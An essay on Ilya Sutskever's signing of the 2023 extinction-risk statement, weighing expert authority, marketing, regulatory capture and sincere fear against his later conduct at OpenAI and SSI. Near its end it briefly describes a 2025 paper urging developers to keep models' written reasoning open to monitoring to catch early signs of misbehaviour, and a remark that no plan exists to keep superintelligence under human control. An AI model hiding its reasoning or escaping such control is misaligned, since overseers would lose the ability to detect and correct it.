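The Center for AI Safety presented the signers as experts on the subject. In its press release, it called them a "historic coalition" that was "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems. Hendrycks compared their position to that of nuclear scientists before the atomic bomb. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, still cites the statement as one that senior researchers endorsed.

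This reading fits Sutskever better than most signers. He had watched from inside OpenAI as language models improved, and he was well placed to know that nobody could yet align a system smarter than people. But whether AI causes extinction also depends on things he had no special knowledge of, such as how governments would respond to a dangerous system. The comparison with nuclear scientists also gives him too much credit, because they had a well-tested theory for estimating what a bomb would do, and nobody in 2023 had anything similar for superintelligence.

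Experts also disagreed. IT Brew (2023) pointed out that Yann LeCun did not sign. LeCun led AI research at Meta and, like Hinton and Bengio, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. A list of signers doesn't show how many other experts read the sentence and declined. Sutskever's name is decent evidence that a very well-informed person took the risk seriously, but no number of signatures can establish that the risk is real.

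### Warning about a technology while building it

Futurism was one of the few outlets to name Sutskever when the statement came out, though only in a list of people who had joined Altman. Its article mocked Altman for warning of extinction while "probably doing more than anyone else alive" to create advanced AI, and added that many other signers were trying to build human-level or superhuman systems. IT Brew made the same complaint about corporate leaders in general. Capital Brief's later commentary, *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, stressed that nobody had forced AI leaders to sign, and called it odd that they now seemed baffled when the public believed them.

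The charge of inconsistency applies more directly to Sutskever than to Altman, because Sutskever did the research himself. His answer, published with Altman and Brockman eight days before the statement, was that other people would build superintelligence anyway. If that is true, a person worried about the risk can consistently want a careful laboratory to build it first.

Any developer can give this answer, even a reckless one, because there is always somebody worse to point to. It would be more convincing from a developer who also said what result would make them stop. Sutskever does not appear to have named such a result. He did move his own research to alignment a few weeks after signing, so he was at least not using the argument as an excuse to carry on as before.

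### Marketing, lobbying and distraction

A more cynical explanation is that the warning was good for business. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) quoted the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant, who had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power helped an executive like Altman with his marketing. According to an essay in Undark, this might work because a public that believes AI could end human existence will also believe that the people making it are doing something important.

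Other critics suspected regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the companies they are meant to restrain. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that CAIS's funding was opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this to Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then got a say when legislators wrote the laws. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted the journalist Natasha Lomas, who observed that the signers had lobbied policymakers to reduce risk instead of calling for a pause, which might have frozen OpenAI's lead. In June, The Atlantic published an essay by Matteo Wong titled "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

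The statement contains no rule that could favour anyone, so it would be a poor way to capture regulators. Many of its signers were also professors with no AI company to promote, though the executives could still profit from a sentence that the professors signed in good faith. The May 2023 post by Sutskever and his co-authors gives more grounds for suspecting regulatory capture, because it proposed strict oversight of the most powerful systems and an exemption for weaker ones. OpenAI would have been among the first companies under that oversight, but it could also have afforded the compliance costs more easily than a newcomer.

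None of these critics offered evidence about Sutskever himself. He did have a financial interest in making OpenAI seem important. At a trial in May 2026 he put the value of his OpenAI stake at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). But two Fortune reporters later wrote that he had talked to staff about a bunker. If he did, marketing doesn't explain it well, because he wasn't speaking to customers.

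The suspicion persisted in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took his post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing" ahead of a share offering that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Yet Hubinger had also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which would be an odd way to attract investors.

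Some critics focused more on the problems the warning drew attention away from than on the signers' motives. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, objected that the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies" were urging attention to the risk of autonomous AI. The Undark essay predicted that mitigating extinction would in practice mean "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to computer science laboratories, which would cost a pittance compared with repairing the harm AI was already doing to jobs, equality and the environment.

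Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". That is true, but legislators have limited time and might not have addressed both. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave a better answer in its newsletter the following week, arguing that some laws would help with both kinds of harm. It supported proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group in the ethics camp, to make developers legally liable for harm and to let people override an AI's decisions. Liability would apply to anything from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons. It would also have been expensive for the AI companies, so CAIS's support for it makes it less likely that CAIS was acting on their behalf.

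Here the critics had a better case against Sutskever than against Hendrycks. In the week before the statement, Sutskever had apparently said explicitly that his concern was not with existing AI. He didn't deny the present harms, but he had decided to work on something else.

### Sincere fear

Most people who wrote about Sutskever individually believed him. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) named him as a signatory and repeated a New York Times report that he had come to fear AI could wipe out humanity. A December 2023 profile in Nature described him as having helped create ChatGPT while worrying about AI safety.

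Hinton was Sutskever's most important defender. Fortune (2024) reported that in June 2024 he told Bloomberg that people "interested in safety like Ilya Sutskever" had wanted to spend significant resources on it, while people "interested in profits like Sam Altman" had not. In October, after winning the Nobel Prize in Physics, he supported Sutskever's decision to fire Altman, again with safety in mind. Hinton had supervised Sutskever's doctorate and knew him far better than any journalist did. But he shared the fear he attributed to Sutskever, and he had no part in the decision to fire Altman.

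All of these judgements also date from after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman. Unless that vote was about the danger of AI, it doesn't show that he meant what he signed in May, though it was natural to see it as proof.

### The vote to remove Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, removed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Staff and investors revolted. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported that within three days Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned. Altman returned within a week of his removal.

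Sutskever explained himself under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, had brought over the company's change from nonprofit to for-profit. *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* reproduces extracts. He had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. It began with the accusation that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. When lawyers asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever answered, "Termination." He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions with the directors "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

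Sutskever doesn't mention extinction in any of his published answers about the vote, and one exchange is evidence against the idea that he was trying to prevent it. Executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which she would be right, but that at the time the answer was "definitely 'No' for me". Someone who believed that OpenAI under Altman was about to endanger humanity would have found it hard to say that.

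Sutskever also opposed a proposal that weekend for Anthropic, which had a stronger reputation for caution, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The only reason he gave was that he didn't want it. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member and at one point supported removing her. So differences in how much board members cared about safety don't fully explain how the board divided.

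Still, the concerns about candour and safety overlapped, because one complaint was that Altman had misled a colleague about a safety check. The memo accused him of lying to Murati about what a company lawyer, Jason Kwon, thought of taking a model through the DSB, OpenAI's internal safety board. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, Murati testified about what seems to be the same episode. She said Altman had wrongly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the review.

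But Sutskever's evidence on this episode was weak. He never spoke to Kwon and relied on Murati, who also supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. By 2025 he accepted that he hadn't known whether Altman wanted the model to go through the review, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

He testified in person on 11 May 2026. Reuters reported that he thought Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI. Toner likewise described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever said he later supported Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. A jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict doesn't settle why the board acted.

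The most plausible explanation is that Sutskever voted to remove Altman because he didn't trust him, and thought trust mattered more at a company trying to build AGI than elsewhere. He could also have really feared extinction, but the vote is weaker evidence of that fear than Hinton implies.

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" before November 2023, though he did not call it a plan because it hadn't been feasible. He was therefore already considering it when he and Altman signed the statement in May and published a joint post about superintelligence, though neither text gives any sign of it.

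His farewell message is another reason not to read too much into short public texts. When he left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati. Six months earlier he had wanted Altman dismissed. He may have changed his mind, but it is at least as likely that he was being polite.

### Safe Superintelligence

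Sutskever announced SSI the month after he left. The name and the founding plan, to release nothing before a safe superintelligence, suggest that he meant what he signed. Under oath, however, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and that SSI's purpose was "to do a new and different kind of research". He didn't mention safety in either answer, but he was giving short replies to opposing lawyers and may not have been trying to describe the company's mission in full.

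Investors have valued SSI highly from the start. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and reportedly another $2 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of around $30 billion. In July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake, investing $5 billion according to press reports. SSI said the money would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

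The total raised is unclear. A Chinese report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), gave $7 billion as the figure before Nvidia's investment, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gave the same figure for the amount raised by late August.

Founding SSI is consistent with both conviction and commercial interest. The case for conviction is that Sutskever gave up the revenue he could have earned from selling an ordinary chatbot, and that SSI turned down an offer from Meta in 2025. But his company is worth billions without a product, so he doesn't need revenue to become rich, and the word "safe" helps attract researchers and investors. The complaint that he is building what he warns against is also stronger now than in 2023, because he runs a company whose only declared aim is to make a superintelligence.

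Outsiders could distinguish the two motives if safety cost SSI money and they could see what the company chose. SSI keeps its research secret, so they have little evidence. Even the product that Globes thought might be close would not settle the question of motive. Releasing a language model would break with the founding plan and bring in money, but Sutskever had already said in 2025 that gradual release might be safer.

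### Later joint statements

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it, but Sutskever does not appear to have.

People are missing from such lists for many reasons, such as not being asked, disliking a clause, or following a lawyer's advice. Sutskever had a more obvious reason, since signing would have meant calling for a ban on his own company's only project. He would probably have stayed off the list whether he thought extinction likely or had stopped worrying about it, so his absence is weak evidence for either view.

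Sutskever still endorsed some joint texts. In July 2025, he and Hinton were among the experts who endorsed a paper on monitoring the reasoning that some AI models write out before they answer. The paper urged developers to keep this reasoning open to monitoring so that they could catch early signs that a model might misbehave. Endorsing it was consistent with his concern about alignment, and the paper's proposal, unlike a ban, would not hinder SSI's work.

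### Warnings as evidence in court

In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* uses the industry's warnings against it, quoting Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's 25% risk estimate and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The groups wrote that the companies were "not wrong" about the danger and that a court should stop them. Neither Sutskever nor SSI is a defendant.

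The plaintiffs combine two of the explanations from 2023. They treat AI leaders both as experts whose warnings deserve belief and as people who act against those warnings. The companies can hardly reply that the warnings were only marketing, because they would be admitting that they had frightened the public for profit.

The suit also makes it harder to see such warnings as free publicity. But the 2023 signers could hardly have foreseen it, so the legal trouble AI companies now face over their leaders' statements is not evidence that anyone knowingly accepted that risk when signing.
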